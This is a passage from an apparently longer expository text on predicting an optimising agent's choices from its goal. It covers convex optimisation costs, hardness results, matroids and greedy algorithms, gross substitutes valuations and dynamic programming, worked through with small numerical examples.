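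These figures are upper bounds, so the actual number of steps may be lower. For example, $f(x,y) = (x^2 + 100y^2)/2$ has $k = 100$. Starting from (1, 1), the first step brings $y$ to zero, but $x$ shrinks by only 1 per cent a step, so a millionfold reduction in squared distance takes about 690 steps. If the predictor measures $y$ in units a tenth as large, the function's contours become circles and one step is enough. Yurii Nesterov's refined version of gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows with the square root of $k$, which would reduce the 1,375 steps to about 140.

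These bounds don't depend on the number of variables, although each step takes more computation when there are more of them. If the function has no minimum curvature, the gap in score is only guaranteed to shrink in proportion to one over the number of steps. The steps also have to run one after another, so a predictor limited to a small, fixed number of steps can't simply copy the method when $k$ is large.

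Interior-point methods handle constraints by adding a penalty that grows without limit near the edge of the feasible set, then weakening it in stages. Boyd and Vandenberghe estimate that solving a convex problem with $n$ variables and $m$ constraints takes roughly as many operations as the largest of $n^3$, $n^2m$ and the number needed to evaluate the functions and their derivatives. For a thousand lamps and five thousand patches, $n^2m$ is five billion operations, which take a few seconds.

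A predictor doesn't have to use the agent's own method, and for linear programs, where the score and constraints are all linear, this can matter a great deal. Many programs solve them by the simplex method, which walks from corner to corner of the feasible set and improves the score as it goes. Disser, Loho and colleagues (2025), in *Lower bounds for ranking-based pivot rules*, note that nobody knows whether any rule for choosing the next corner always keeps the number of steps polynomial. They add that predicting the behaviour of certain rules is PSPACE-complete, so replaying such an agent may be about as hard as deciding whether a STRIPS plan exists. But interior-point methods find the best score in polynomial time, so the outcome is much easier to predict than the walk. (If several corners tie for the best score, the corner where the agent stops can depend on the walk. Linear programs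 are also P-complete, so helpers working in parallel probably can't reduce the work to a few rounds.)

### Optimising and separating

The ellipsoid method is slower, but it requires very little information about the feasible set. It starts with a ball large enough to contain every feasible option and tests the centre. If the centre isn't feasible, the method needs a separating plane, a flat surface with the centre on one side and the whole feasible set on the other. If the centre is feasible, the slope of the score there shows which half of the ball can't contain anything better. Either way, the method discards half of the ball, encloses the rest in a new ellipsoid, and repeats.

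Each round multiplies the volume by at most $e^{-1/(2n)}$, which guarantees a reduction of only about half a per cent when there are 100 variables. Bubeck observes that people almost never use the method in practice, because it is too rigid to take advantage of easy problems. It is important in theory because it shows that anyone who can separate points from a convex set quickly can also optimise over the set quickly, however many constraints define it.

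For example, Boyd and Vandenberghe discuss the constraint that no 10 lamps may use more than half of the total power. With 1,000 lamps there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ groups of 10, and each group is a separate constraint. But a setting can be tested by adding up the power of the 10 lamps that use the most. If they use more than half of the total, their constraint gives the separating plane.

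Martin Grötschel, László Lovász and Alexander Schrijver proved the converse, that fast optimisation gives fast separation. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) sets out their conditions. The answers are approximate, and going from separation to optimisation requires knowing the radius of a ball that contains the set. Testing whether a point is in the set can replace separation if one also knows the centre and radius of some ball inside the set. The original method for doing this seems to need at least $n^{10}$ membership tests for $n$ variables, or $10^{20}$ for 100 variables. *Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles* (2017) reduces this to about $n^2$, or 10,000, ignoring logarithmic factors.

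### Convex goals that are still hard

The equivalence also shows that a convex problem can be hard to solve, because finding the best option is hard whenever it is hard to tell whether an option is feasible. The standard example is the set of copositive matrices. A symmetric matrix $M$ is copositive if $x^TMx \ge 0$ for every vector $x$ with no negative entries. A mixture of two copositive matrices is copositive, so the set is convex. Any linear score on it is also convex, so every local optimum is global, but linear optimisation over the set is NP-hard.

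The problem of finding the largest group of mutual friends, which is NP-hard, fits into this form. Let $N$ be a matrix with a 1 for every pair of people who are not friends and 0 elsewhere, let $I$ be the identity matrix, and let $J$ be a matrix of ones. Etienne de Klerk and Dmitrii Pasechnik showed in 2002 that the size of the largest group is the smallest number $\lambda$ for which

$$\lambda(I + N) - J$$

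is copositive. For two friends and a third person who knows neither of them, the answer is 2. This is a convex problem with a single variable, and a predictor could halve the range of $\lambda$ as in water-filling. But each trial requires deciding whether a matrix is copositive, and that is where all the difficulty lies.

*Engineering and Business Applications of Sum of Squares Polynomials* (2019) credits Murty and Kabadi with proving in 1987 that this test is hard, and contrasts it with an easier one. A matrix is positive semidefinite if $x^TMx \ge 0$ for all lists $x$, including those with negative entries, and a computer can check this in polynomial time. A single list $x$ with no negative entries and $x^TMx < 0$ proves that a matrix is not copositive, but no known kind of short proof works for every matrix that is copositive.

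Making a hard problem convex therefore doesn't necessarily make it easier. *Demystifying the characterization of SDP matrices in mathematical programming* (2022) rewrites a nonconvex quadratic problem exactly as a linear one over a related convex set, the completely positive matrices, and notes that the difficulty lies in that constraint. A predictor can replace the hard set with a larger one whose membership is easy to test. *On Completely Positive and Semidefinite Programs for Moment Bounds* (2026) describes relaxations of this kind, which give a bound on the optimal value but don't necessarily identify the option that achieves it.

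A convex problem can also be hard because the answer is too long to write down. Suppose $x_1 \ge 2$ and each later variable must be at least the square of the one before. These constraints are convex, but with 40 variables the last is at least $2^{2^{39}}$, which has about 550 billion binary digits. Slot and colleagues point out that semidefinite programs, which are convex problems about positive semidefinite matrices, can behave like this, so the ellipsoid method doesn't solve all of them in polynomial time. They proved that the answer can't be too long in this way when the agent minimises a convex polynomial subject to linear constraints. Their result gave the first polynomial-time method for such goals, even for unconstrained polynomials of degree four.

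### Options that come whole

Many choices are all or nothing, and this breaks convexity because an agent can't buy half a lorry. Suppose an agent can carry 10 kg and wants the most valuable load. The items weigh 6, 5 and 5 kg and are worth £12, £9 and £9.

| | First item | Second and third items | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can split items | all 6 kg | 4 kg between them | £19.20 |
| Agent must take whole items | none | both | £18 |

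The first item is worth £2 a kilogram and the others £1.80, so an agent that can split items takes all of the first. An agent that can't split them leaves it behind, because taking it would leave 4 kg of capacity unused. Rounding the divisible solution down to whole items gives a load worth only £12. The divisible solution still gives an upper bound of £19.20 on the value of any whole-item load, but it is a poor guide to which items the agent will take.

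In the shopping example, the best bundle if the goods are divisible is 25, 6 and 2 units. These are whole numbers, so it is also the best whole-unit bundle. With £99, the best divisible bundle is 24.75, 5.94 and 1.98 units, but the best whole-unit bundle is 27, 5 and 2 rather than the closer 24, 6 and 2. The agent therefore buys more of the first good when it has less money.

Boyd and Vandenberghe also ask what happens to the lamp problem if no more than half of the lamps may be on. This rule looks much like the one about the 10 brightest lamps, but it makes the problem extremely difficult, because the agent must now choose which lamps to turn on as well as their power. They conclude that untrained intuition is a poor guide to which problems are easy.

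### Without convexity

When the objective isn't convex, an agent that only moves downhill can end up in different places depending on where it starts, so the goal alone may not be enough to predict where it stops. For example, $f(x) = (x^2 - 1)^2 + 0.2x$ has two valleys. An agent that takes small steps from $x = 2$ stops near 0.97, where $f$ is about 0.20, and one that starts at $-2$ stops near $-1.02$, where $f$ is about $-0.20$.

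The predictor might settle for any point where gradient descent could stop, meaning one that satisfies the KKT conditions. A bounded feasible set with linear edges always contains such a point, and it is easy to check whether a given point qualifies. But *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) proves that finding one is CLS-complete, even with only two variables that range over a square. CLS, for continuous local search, is a class of problems whose solutions always exist and are easy to check, but may take a huge number of small improvements to reach. The CLS-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for them. Finding a true local minimum is harder still, and a polynomial-time method for it would also give one for every NP-complete problem.

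This hardness applies only when the stopping point must be found very precisely. Fearnley and colleagues show that gradient descent finds a rough stopping point in polynomial time, even with many variables. So if an agent stops when its progress becomes slow, a predictor can often replay its search, but the prediction then comes from copying the search and not from the goal.

Later work found the same hardness in much simpler functions. *The Complexity of Computing KKT Solutions of Quadratic Programs* (2023) proved it for quadratic functions whose variables each range between 0 and 1, and *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* (2024) proved it for variables that are shares of a fixed total. Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Ioannidis (2026), in *The Complexity of KKT Points of Quadratic Programs with Polynomially-Bounded Coefficients*, showed that the problem stays hard when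 all the numbers in the goal are small. Their proof replaces each tiny coefficient with a chain of extra variables, each about half the value of the one before.

Deligkas and colleagues also identify an easy case, in which the function has products of different variables but no squares, and its coefficients are small whole numbers. An example is dividing 100 people into two camps to separate as many pairs of enemies as possible. One can start with any division and move one person at a time whenever that separates more pairs. There are at most 4,950 pairs, so the process ends within 4,950 moves. At least half of the enemy pairs are then apart, because anyone with most of their enemies in their own camp would have moved. Finding the best division is NP-hard, so the predictor knows that at least half of the pairs will be apart but can't say who ends up in which camp.

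### Nonconvex goals without traps

Some nonconvex goals are almost as useful for prediction as convex ones. One example is minimising $(xy - 1)^2$. The points (1, 1) and $(-1, -1)$ both score 0, but the point halfway between them scores 1, so the function isn't convex. Its slope is zero only at the origin and along the curve $xy = 1$, where the score is 0. The function curves down in some directions at the origin, so an agent moving downhill from a nearby point will almost always move away from it. We can predict that the agent's score will approach 0, but not where on the curve it will stop.

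Researchers call a landscape like this benign, meaning that every local minimum is global and every other point with zero slope has a direction that curves downwards. *Improved Global Landscape Guarantees for Low-rank Factorization in Synchronization* (2026) lists several practical problems that researchers have analysed for this property, including phase retrieval (recovering a signal from measurements of its strength alone), filling in the missing entries of a matrix, and dictionary learning. Whether the landscape is benign usually depends on conditions such as how much data there is or how noisy it is.

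Adding variables can sometimes remove bad local minima. For the problem of working out the positions of points from the distances between them, *Doubling the dimension yields a benign landscape for the squared-stress* (2026) shows that the bad local minima disappear if the search lets the points move in twice as many dimensions. Intuitively, a point stuck behind others on a flat surface can get past them if it can also move upwards.

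Such results need care because the downward curve may be missing at some of the points with zero slope. In $(xyz - 1)^2$, every second derivative at the origin is zero, so an agent that starts nearby leaves very slowly. *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) reports the same weakness in deeper models of this type, although every local minimum is still global.

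A result for an idealised problem may also fail for the real one. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (Wang, Díaz and Jiang, 2026) studies a version of phase retrieval designed to tolerate bad measurements. The problem has no false minima with unlimited data, but with any finite sample there is a chance of sharp ones, and this chance doesn't shrink to zero as the sample grows.

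Minimizing a loss can still be slow even when it has no bad local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies tree tensor networks, which represent a huge table of numbers as a combination of small ones. Under a technical condition, every local minimum is global, yet fitting the network is still hard in the worst case.

A practical check for all of these problems is to run a downhill method from several starting points. If two runs stop at clearly different scores, either the goal has traps or one run stopped too early. Running both for more steps helps tell these apart, because a run in a long valley keeps improving while a run in a trap doesn't. If all the runs reach the same score, that is some evidence that there are no traps, but they may all have missed a better valley.

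## Goals solved by taking the best next item

The agent with a 10 kg limit did badly by packing the items with the most value per kilogram first, because it couldn't split items. But some all-or-nothing goals can be solved with a greedy algorithm, which always takes the best next item and never reconsiders.

Suppose a company wants to connect four sites, A, B, C and D, with cable as cheaply as possible. It can build five links:

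| | AB | BC | AC | CD | BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Cost in a dearer country | 1 | 10 | 11 | 50 | 60 |

The cheapest network has no loops, because the company could remove one link from a loop and still connect every site. A loop-free network that reaches every site is called a spanning tree, and there are eight of them here. The greedy algorithm goes through the links from cheapest to most expensive. It takes AB and BC, skips AC because A and C are already connected through B, takes CD, and skips BD. The total cost is 7, and every other tree costs at least 8.

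The algorithm never compared the eight trees. With 20 sites and a possible link between every pair, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ trees, but the predictor only has to sort 190 links and check whether adding each one would create a loop.

In the more expensive country, the links come in the same order, so the greedy algorithm makes the same choices and the company builds the same tree, for 61. To predict which links the company will build, we only need to know how it ranks them. We would need to know what each link costs only to predict the bill. This is a big advantage, because it's often much easier to find out that someone prefers one thing to another than by how much.

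We can also predict whether the company will build a particular link without working out the whole tree. If no two links cost the same, the company will build a link exactly when no route made of cheaper links connects its ends. It won't build BD, for instance, because BC and CD are both cheaper and connect B to D. Many helpers could check all the links at the same time, so we don't have to go through them one by one as the algorithm does.

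### Why it works

The greedy algorithm succeeds here because of a property of loop-free sets of links. Take a finite collection of items and a rule for which sets of them the agent may choose. The allowed sets form a matroid if they meet three conditions:

1. The empty set is allowed.
2. Every subset of an allowed set is allowed.
3. If $X$ and $Y$ are allowed and $X$ has more items, then some item in $X$ but not in $Y$ can join $Y$, and the enlarged set is still allowed.

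The third condition is the exchange property. It holds for links because each link added without closing a loop reduces the number of separate groups of sites by one. If $X$ has more links than $Y$, it leaves fewer groups, so at least one link in $X$ joins two groups that are separate in $Y$, and adding that link to $Y$ doesn't close a loop.

Rules such as "at most five items" or "at most two items from each category" also give matroids. Cunningham (2012), in *The Coming of the Matroids*, traces the idea to a 1935 paper by the mathematician Hassler Whitney, whose main example was sets of independent columns in a matrix. Optimisation researchers paid little attention to matroids until the 1960s, when Jack Edmonds began to promote them.

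Suppose that each item has a value of zero or more, that a set is worth the sum of its items, and that the rule for which sets are allowed meets the first two conditions. By the Rado–Edmonds theorem, the greedy algorithm then finds the best allowed set for every choice of values if and only if the allowed sets form a matroid. *The greedy algorithm and the independent set polytope*, a textbook chapter, credits Richard Rado (1957) with showing that greedy works on matroids, and David Gale (1968) and Edmonds (1971) with the converse. *A Formal Analysis of Algorithms for Matroids and Greedoids* (Abdulaziz, Ammer and Rimpapa, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof of both directions.

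*Matroid Polytopes* (2009) gives a short version of the proof. Suppose the greedy algorithm has so far chosen a set $I$ that is part of some best full set $B$, where "full" means that nothing more can join it. This is true at the start, when $I$ is empty. If the algorithm next adds an item $y$ that is in $B$, the new set is still part of $B$. If $y$ isn't in $B$, the exchange property lets us add items from $B$ to $I + y$ until the set is as large as $B$. The result is $B$ with $y$ in place of a single item $z$. The algorithm could have taken $z$ instead of $y$, so $y$ is worth at least as much as $z$, and the new full set is worth at least as much as $B$. The algorithm's choices are therefore still part of some best full set after every step, so the set it ends with is a best one.

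The same swap works in the cable example, with low cost in place of high value. Suppose the proposed tree is AB, AC and CD, which costs 8. Adding BC closes a loop through A, B and C, and removing AC leaves the greedy tree, which costs 7.

For the converse, suppose the exchange property fails. Then there are an allowed set $I$ with $k$ items and a larger allowed set $J$ such that no item in $J$ outside $I$ can be added to $I$. Let each item in $I$ be worth $k+2$, each other item in $J$ be worth $k+1$, and everything else be worth nothing. The greedy algorithm takes all of $I$ and then can't add anything of value, so its total is $k(k+2) = k^2 + 2k$. But $J$ is worth at least $(k+1)^2$, which is one more.

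The theorem doesn't require the agent to use the greedy algorithm. Abdulaziz and colleagues also study networks that grow outwards from a starting point, where each new link must touch the part already built. These don't form a matroid, since a company based at A can't start with BC, but they have a related exchange property that makes the greedy algorithm exact. A company based at A builds AB, BC and CD in that order, and one based at D builds CD, BC and AB, but both end up with the same network.

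If several items are equally good, there may be more than one best set. Edmonds (1971) proved in *Matroids and the Greedy Algorithm* that all the best full sets in a matroid have the same list of values. For example, if BC and AC both cost 2, we can't predict which the company will build, but we know it will build one link at each of the costs 1, 2 and 4.

### The cost, and the test for allowed sets

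For 1,000 items, the greedy algorithm makes roughly 10,000 comparisons to sort them, then runs 1,000 tests to check whether each item can be added. The whole calculation is therefore fast if each test is fast. For cables, each test is a search for a route between two sites.

Testing whether the next item fits can take more work. Suppose an employer wants the most valuable team it can find jobs for, and each person is worth the same in any job they are qualified for. The sets of people who can all have jobs at once form a matroid, so the employer can take people in order of value. But to test whether the next person fits, it may have to move several people it has already hired to other jobs. Edmonds points out that there is a good method for this test, but that turning it into a question about matrices and solving that by ordinary elimination would be very slow.

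### When the best next item is a mistake

Four houses, P, Q, R and S, stand in a row. An agent can connect neighbouring houses, but no house may have more than one connection. PQ is worth 3, QR is worth 4 and RS is worth 3. The greedy algorithm takes QR, which rules out the other two, and earns 4. The best choice is PQ and RS, which earn 6.

We can see the problem without knowing the values. Nothing can be added to the set containing only QR or to the set of PQ and RS, but the two sets have different sizes. In a matroid, the exchange property would allow the smaller set to grow. The 10 kg load in the earlier example fails in the same way, since no other item fits with the 6 kg item or with the two 5 kg items.

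The test is whether, within every selection of the items, all the full sets have the same size. Checking this only when every item is available isn't enough. Suppose the houses stand in a ring, so that S and P are also neighbours. Every full set then has two connections, either PQ and RS or QR and SP. But if SP is worth nothing, the agent faces the original row, where the greedy algorithm may fail.

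Outside matroids, the ranking of the items may not be enough to determine the best choice. If QR were worth 7 instead of 4, the ranking would be the same, but the best choice would be QR alone. If an agent's choice changes when the values change but their order doesn't, its options don't form a matroid or its score isn't a simple sum.

Korte and Hausmann showed that in such cases the greedy algorithm always earns at least $q$ times the optimal value, and exactly that for some choice of values. Each selection of items has a ratio, the size of its smallest full set divided by the size of its largest, and $q$ is the lowest of these ratios. For the row of houses, $q$ is 1/2 and the algorithm earned 4, so a predictor who has run it knows that the best score is between 4 and 8, but not which connections the agent will make.

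### Following two sets of rules, or three

A goal can be easy to solve even if the greedy algorithm fails on it. In the assignment problem, suppose P and R are workers, Q and S are jobs, and PQ means worker P does job Q. The agent can give each worker at most one job and each job to at most one worker. Each rule by itself gives a matroid, but the two together don't. The greedy algorithm gives job Q to worker R, which leaves P with nothing to do.

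The remedy is to allow chains of swaps, such as giving job Q to P, taking it away from R, and giving R job S instead. Abdulaziz and colleagues verified an algorithm that uses such chains to find the largest set allowed by both of any two given matroids. It repeatedly looks for the shortest chain that enlarges the set, and when no such chain exists, the set is as large as possible. With 100 items and a largest set of 20, it needs at most about 40,000 tests of whether a set is allowed, compared with $5.4 \times 10^{20}$ possible sets of 20 items.

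A short proof can also show that the answer is right. If the items are divided into two groups, a set that satisfies both rules can have no more items than the first rule permits from one group plus the second rule permits from the other. Edmonds proved that there is always a division for which this limit equals the size of the largest such set.

For example, suppose two workers can only do job 1, and a third can do jobs 1, 2 and 3. Put the three pairings that involve job 1 in one group, and the third worker's other two pairings in another. At most one pairing can be chosen from the first group, because each job goes to at most one worker, and at most one from the second, because each worker gets at most one job. So at most two workers can have jobs.

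When the items have different values, a polynomial-time method can still find the best set for two matroids. Cunningham credits the method to Edmonds and Eugene Lawler, and Edmonds called it much more complicated than the greedy algorithm but not much less efficient. Edmonds also found a polynomial-time method for choosing connections that don't share a house when any two houses can be neighbours, a problem that doesn't reduce to two matroids in this way.

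With three matroids, the problem is NP-hard. In Edmonds's example, the items are one-way roads between cities. The first rule is that the chosen roads contain no loops, even ignoring their directions, and the second is that at most one chosen road enters each city. With these two rules, a full set can be a network that carries goods from one city to all the others, and the cheapest such network is easy to find. A third rule, that at most one chosen road leaves each city, stops the network from branching, so it becomes a single route through every city. Finding the cheapest such route is a version of the travelling salesman's problem.

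### Bundles whose items affect each other

So far each item has had a fixed value, but an item's value often depends on what else the agent has. Suppose a shopper values a tablet at £250 and a laptop at £500, but both together at only £550, because they have many of the same uses. She also values a bicycle at £250, whatever else she has. The tablet costs £100, the laptop £400 and the bicycle £120, and she wants the bundle whose value most exceeds its price.

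The greedy algorithm now recalculates at every step how much each remaining item would add to the gain. At first the tablet would add £150, the bicycle £130 and the laptop £100, so it takes the tablet. The laptop would then add £300 of value but cost £400, so the algorithm takes the bicycle and stops. This is the best bundle, with a gain of £280. If the price of the tablet rises to £200, the algorithm takes the bicycle and then the laptop, which is again the best bundle, with a gain of £230.

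The shopper still buys the bicycle after the tablet's price goes up. A valuation has the gross substitutes property if this always happens. That is, if some prices rise, there is still a best bundle that includes every item she was buying whose price hasn't changed. Feldman (2025), in *Combinatorial Contract Design*, gives the counterpart of the Rado–Edmonds theorem for bundles. The greedy algorithm finds a best bundle at every set of prices if and only if the valuation has this property. (A contractor paid a share of a project's revenue chooses tasks in the same way, with each task's cost divided by his share as its price, so his choice can shift when the share changes.)

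The economists Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford introduced the property in their work on markets. Researchers in other fields discovered it independently under other names, as Paes Leme explains in *Gross Substitutability*.

The condition that raising one item's price never makes the agent drop another item is easy to violate. Suppose a walker values water at £1 a litre, up to two litres. A two-litre bottle costs £1.20 and two one-litre bottles cost 30p each. The large bottle gains him 80p and a small one 70p, so the greedy algorithm takes the large one and stops, because he has no use for more water. Two small bottles would have gained him £1.40. If the price of one small bottle rises to £1.10, his best choice becomes the large bottle, so he stops buying the other small bottle too.

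There is a test that uses only the values. For any bundle the agent already has, including an empty one, and any three other items, the extra value of one item is added to the extra value of the other two together. This can be done in three ways, and at least two of the three totals must tie for largest. For the tablet, laptop and bicycle, the totals are £1,000, £1,000 and £800, so they pass. For the bottles, they are £4, £3 and £3, so they fail. The valuation must also be submodular, which means that an item never adds more value to a larger bundle than to a smaller one inside it.

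With 20 items, the first part of the test takes about 150 million comparisons, which a computer can do quickly. With 60 items it takes about $5 \times 10^{21}$, so the predictor needs another reason to believe that the property holds. It could get one by building the valuation from simple pieces, as with convex functions. But Balkanski and Paes Leme (2018), in *On the Construction of Substitutes*, proved that some gross substitutes valuations are not weighted sums of the most natural pieces, matroid rank functions. These functions score a bundle by the size of the largest allowed set inside it.

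Gross substitutes excludes items that are worth more together. Suppose a left shoe and a right shoe are worth nothing separately and £10 as a pair, and each costs £1. Buying either shoe alone loses £1, so the greedy algorithm buys nothing. *Ultra Efficient Contracts* (Feldman and Yashin, 2025) uses a pair like this to explain a wider class, the ultra valuations. For these, the predictor keeps adding the best next item, even at a loss, until no items remain, and then picks the stage with the largest gain. Here the gains at each stage are £0, −£1 and £8, so the shopper buys both shoes.

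Taking the best next item works for an ultra valuation because the greedy set at each stage is the best bundle of its size. Ultra valuations are those that pass the three-item test, whether or not they are submodular. The shoes pass automatically because there are fewer than three items to test. The procedure also takes little computation, since 100 items require looking up the values of at most 5,050 bundles. It fails for the walker because it starts with the large bottle and never reaches the two small ones.

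### A guaranteed share of the best score

Many submodular goals don't have the gross substitutes property, but the greedy algorithm may still help predict the score. If the agent can choose at most $k$ items, the items are free, and having more never lowers the score, the algorithm achieves at least $1 - 1/e$ of the optimal score, or about 63 per cent.

To see why, suppose the algorithm's current set scores less than the best set of $k$ items. Adding all $k$ of them would close the gap. Because the goal is submodular, their separate contributions add up to at least their joint contribution, so at least one of them would close at least $1/k$ of the gap by itself. The algorithm takes the best next item, so each step closes at least that much. After $k$ steps, the remaining gap is at most $(1 - 1/k)^k \le 1/e$ of the optimal value.

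For example, suppose a phone company can build two masts and wants to cover as many villages as possible. A northern mast would cover four villages and a southern mast four others. A central mast would cover two of the northern villages, two of the southern ones and one other village. The greedy algorithm starts with the central mast, which covers five, and then adds either of the others, for a total of seven. The northern and southern masts together would cover eight, which is the best possible.

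With two masts, the guarantee is 75 per cent, so a predictor who has run the algorithm knows that the best total is between 7 and 9. That is a useful forecast of the score, but the algorithm wrongly includes the central mast, which isn't in the best plan. Unless NP-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than 63 per cent of the best total for every goal of this kind, so the agent may miss the optimum too.

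The guarantee doesn't apply when items have prices. Suppose the walker now values water at £1 a litre, up to ten litres, and can buy a ten-litre bottle for £9 or one-litre bottles for 10p each. The greedy algorithm takes the large bottle, for a gain of £1. Ten small bottles would gain him £9, and with larger numbers the shortfall can be arbitrarily large.

### Goals that are too long to write down

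The cable company's goal takes little space to write down, because a list of links and their costs is enough to work out the cost of any network. A valuation over bundles may need much more space, because 60 items form about 10^18 bundles and each could have its own value.

Gross substitutes is a restrictive property, but it doesn't guarantee that a valuation has a short description, even an approximate one. Balcan and Harvey (2010) proved in *Submodular Functions* that, for $n$ items, there are gross substitutes valuations for which every description of polynomial length gets some bundle's value wrong by a factor of roughly $n^{1/3}$, ignoring logarithmic terms. For 1,000 items, that factor is about 10.

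The proof constructs a collection of bundles whose size grows faster than any polynomial in $n$, and each bundle can have either a high or a low value. Every pattern of high and low values produces a matroid rank function, which has the gross substitutes property. The values of the other bundles therefore give no information about whether a given bundle's value is high or low, so a description has to record each one separately.

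An approximate valuation can also mislead a predictor who only wants to know the best bundle. For some valuations that are close to a simple sum of item values, finding the best bundle at given prices takes exponentially many look-ups. The greedy algorithm does better if the valuation is also close to submodular, and its performance then declines gradually.

These results show that a goal can be hard to write down in advance, but predicting from it isn't necessarily hard. The greedy algorithm only needs the values of the bundles it considers. If a shopper with a gross substitutes valuation can say what any bundle is worth to her, a predictor can find her best bundle from 100 items by asking at most 5,050 questions, even if nobody could write out all her preferences.

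## Goals solved by working backwards through states

Greedy algorithms fail when an attractive choice now rules out better options later. This often happens when an agent acts in sequence, because an easy first step may lead to a state that is hard to leave. For many such goals, a predictor can work backwards from the end to calculate the value of each state.

Suppose a driver wants the cheapest route from S to T. She has to pass through A or B, then C or D, then E or F. The roads cost, in pounds:

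| SA | SB | AC | AD | BC | BD | CE | CF | DE | DF | ET | FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

If she always took the cheapest next road, she would go through A, D and E and pay £15. To find the cheapest route, we work backwards from the last towns. The rest of the journey costs £6 from E and £3 from F. From C, she would pay 4 + 6 = £10 through E or 2 + 3 = £5 through F, so C is £5 from the end. Likewise, D is £7 from the end (through E), A is £12 (through C) and B is £8 (through C). From S, she would pay 2 + 12 = £14 through A or 4 + 8 = £12 through B. So she will go through B, C and F and pay £12.

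This took seven numbers, one for each town except T, and there are only eight routes, so it saved almost no work. But with 20 stages of ten towns each, there are $10^{20}$ routes, and the predictor needs only 201 numbers and 1,910 additions.

The method is exact because the driver's choices after C don't depend on how she got there. If a route through C didn't take the cheapest way from there, she could save money by changing the part after C. So once we know the cheapest way to finish from C, we can ignore the others.

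We can also use the seven numbers to predict journeys that go wrong. If a closed road forces the driver to D, we already know she will continue through E and pay another £7.

### The Bellman equation

The general form of this problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a cost or reward for each action. The probabilities may depend on the current state but not on how the agent reached it. The value function $v(s)$ is the lowest expected total cost from state $s$ onward, and it satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

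$$v(s) = \min_a \Big[\, c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \Big]$$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of action $a$ in state $s$, and the sum is the average value of the next state. If the problem uses rewards instead of costs, the minimum becomes a maximum.

Todorov (2009) explains in *Efficient computation of optimal actions* that the number of possible futures grows exponentially with time, but the value function summarizes everything relevant about them in one number per state. An agent that knows these numbers can act greedily, choosing the action with the lowest sum of immediate cost and the value of the next state.

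Suppose roadworks on the road from C to F divert half of the drivers to E, at no extra cost. Going from C towards F now costs £2 plus the average of £3 and £6, so the expected cost from C to the end is £6.50. From B it is £9.50, and from S it is £13.50. The driver will still go through B to C and head for F, but half of the time she will be diverted through E. Her goal therefore determines her policy, meaning the action she takes in each state, while chance determines her route. Someone starting from A would now go through D, even though A isn't on the road with the roadworks.

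Some tasks never end, so their total cost would be infinite. A common solution is to discount later costs, multiplying those one step later by a factor $\gamma$ below 1, those two steps later by $\gamma^2$, and so on. There is no last stage to start from, but the predictor can use value iteration, which starts with any values and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to every state. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so cutting it to 1 per cent of its initial size takes at most 44 sweeps when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

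A single sweep can also check values from any source, including a guess. If it changes no value by more than £1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, every value is within £10 of its true value.

*On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013) describes another method, which turns the problem into a linear program. The program finds the largest state values such that no state's value exceeds the cost of any action there plus the expected discounted value of the next state. At these largest values, the Bellman equation holds in every state. With 100 states and ten actions there are $10^{100}$ policies, but the program has only 100 variables and 1,000 constraints, and a computer can solve it in polynomial time.

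Copying the agent's own method can take much longer. In policy iteration, the agent starts with some policy, works out its cost from every state, switches to better actions, and repeats. Littman and colleagues describe an example by Mary Melekopoglou and Anne Condon in which the agent improves one state at a time in a fixed order. The first policy and the best one differ in a single state, but with 100 states the agent goes through about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ policies to reach the best one. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) mentions a proof by John Fearnley and Rahul Savani that determining the outcome of policy iteration is PSPACE-complete. As with the simplex method, the predictor can use a faster method instead, because the optimal values are unique, though several policies may achieve them.

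### A value function with one number in it

A table of values is impossible when there are infinitely many states, but sometimes a formula can replace it. The best-known case is linear-quadratic control, in which the next state is a linear function of the state and action, and the costs are quadratic.

Suppose the state $x$ is the agent's distance from where it wants to be. The action $u$ changes it to $x + u$, and each step costs $x^2 + u^2$, so the agent dislikes both being far away and moving fast. If it starts twice as far away and doubles every action, every cost is four times as high. The value must therefore be $Px^2$ for some number $P$. The Bellman equation becomes

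$$Px^2 = \min_u \big[\, x^2 + u^2 + P(x+u)^2 \big]$$

The expression in brackets is a bowl in $u$, and its slope is zero at $u = -\frac{P}{1+P}x$. Substituting this action and dividing by $x^2$ gives

$$P = 1 + \frac{P}{1+P}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad P^2 = P + 1$$

This is a simple case of the Riccati equation. Its positive solution is the golden ratio, 1.618 (the negative one would make the total cost negative). The agent's action is $-0.618x$, so each step leaves it 0.382 times as far from 0. Starting at 10, it moves to 3.82, then 1.46, then 0.56, and its total cost is 161.8.

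We can also work backwards from a deadline. With one, two, three and four steps left, $P$ is 1, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.615. An agent with five steps left therefore acts almost exactly like one with no deadline, so a predictor needs to know the deadline only if it is very close.

Random pushes to the state at every step don't change the agent's rule if they average zero, though they raise its costs. If the pushes have a standard deviation of 1, the state ends up varying around zero with a standard deviation of 1.08.

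With many variables, $P$ becomes a matrix. For 100 variables it has 5,050 distinct entries, which a computer can find quickly. A table with ten levels for each variable would need $10^{100}$ entries.

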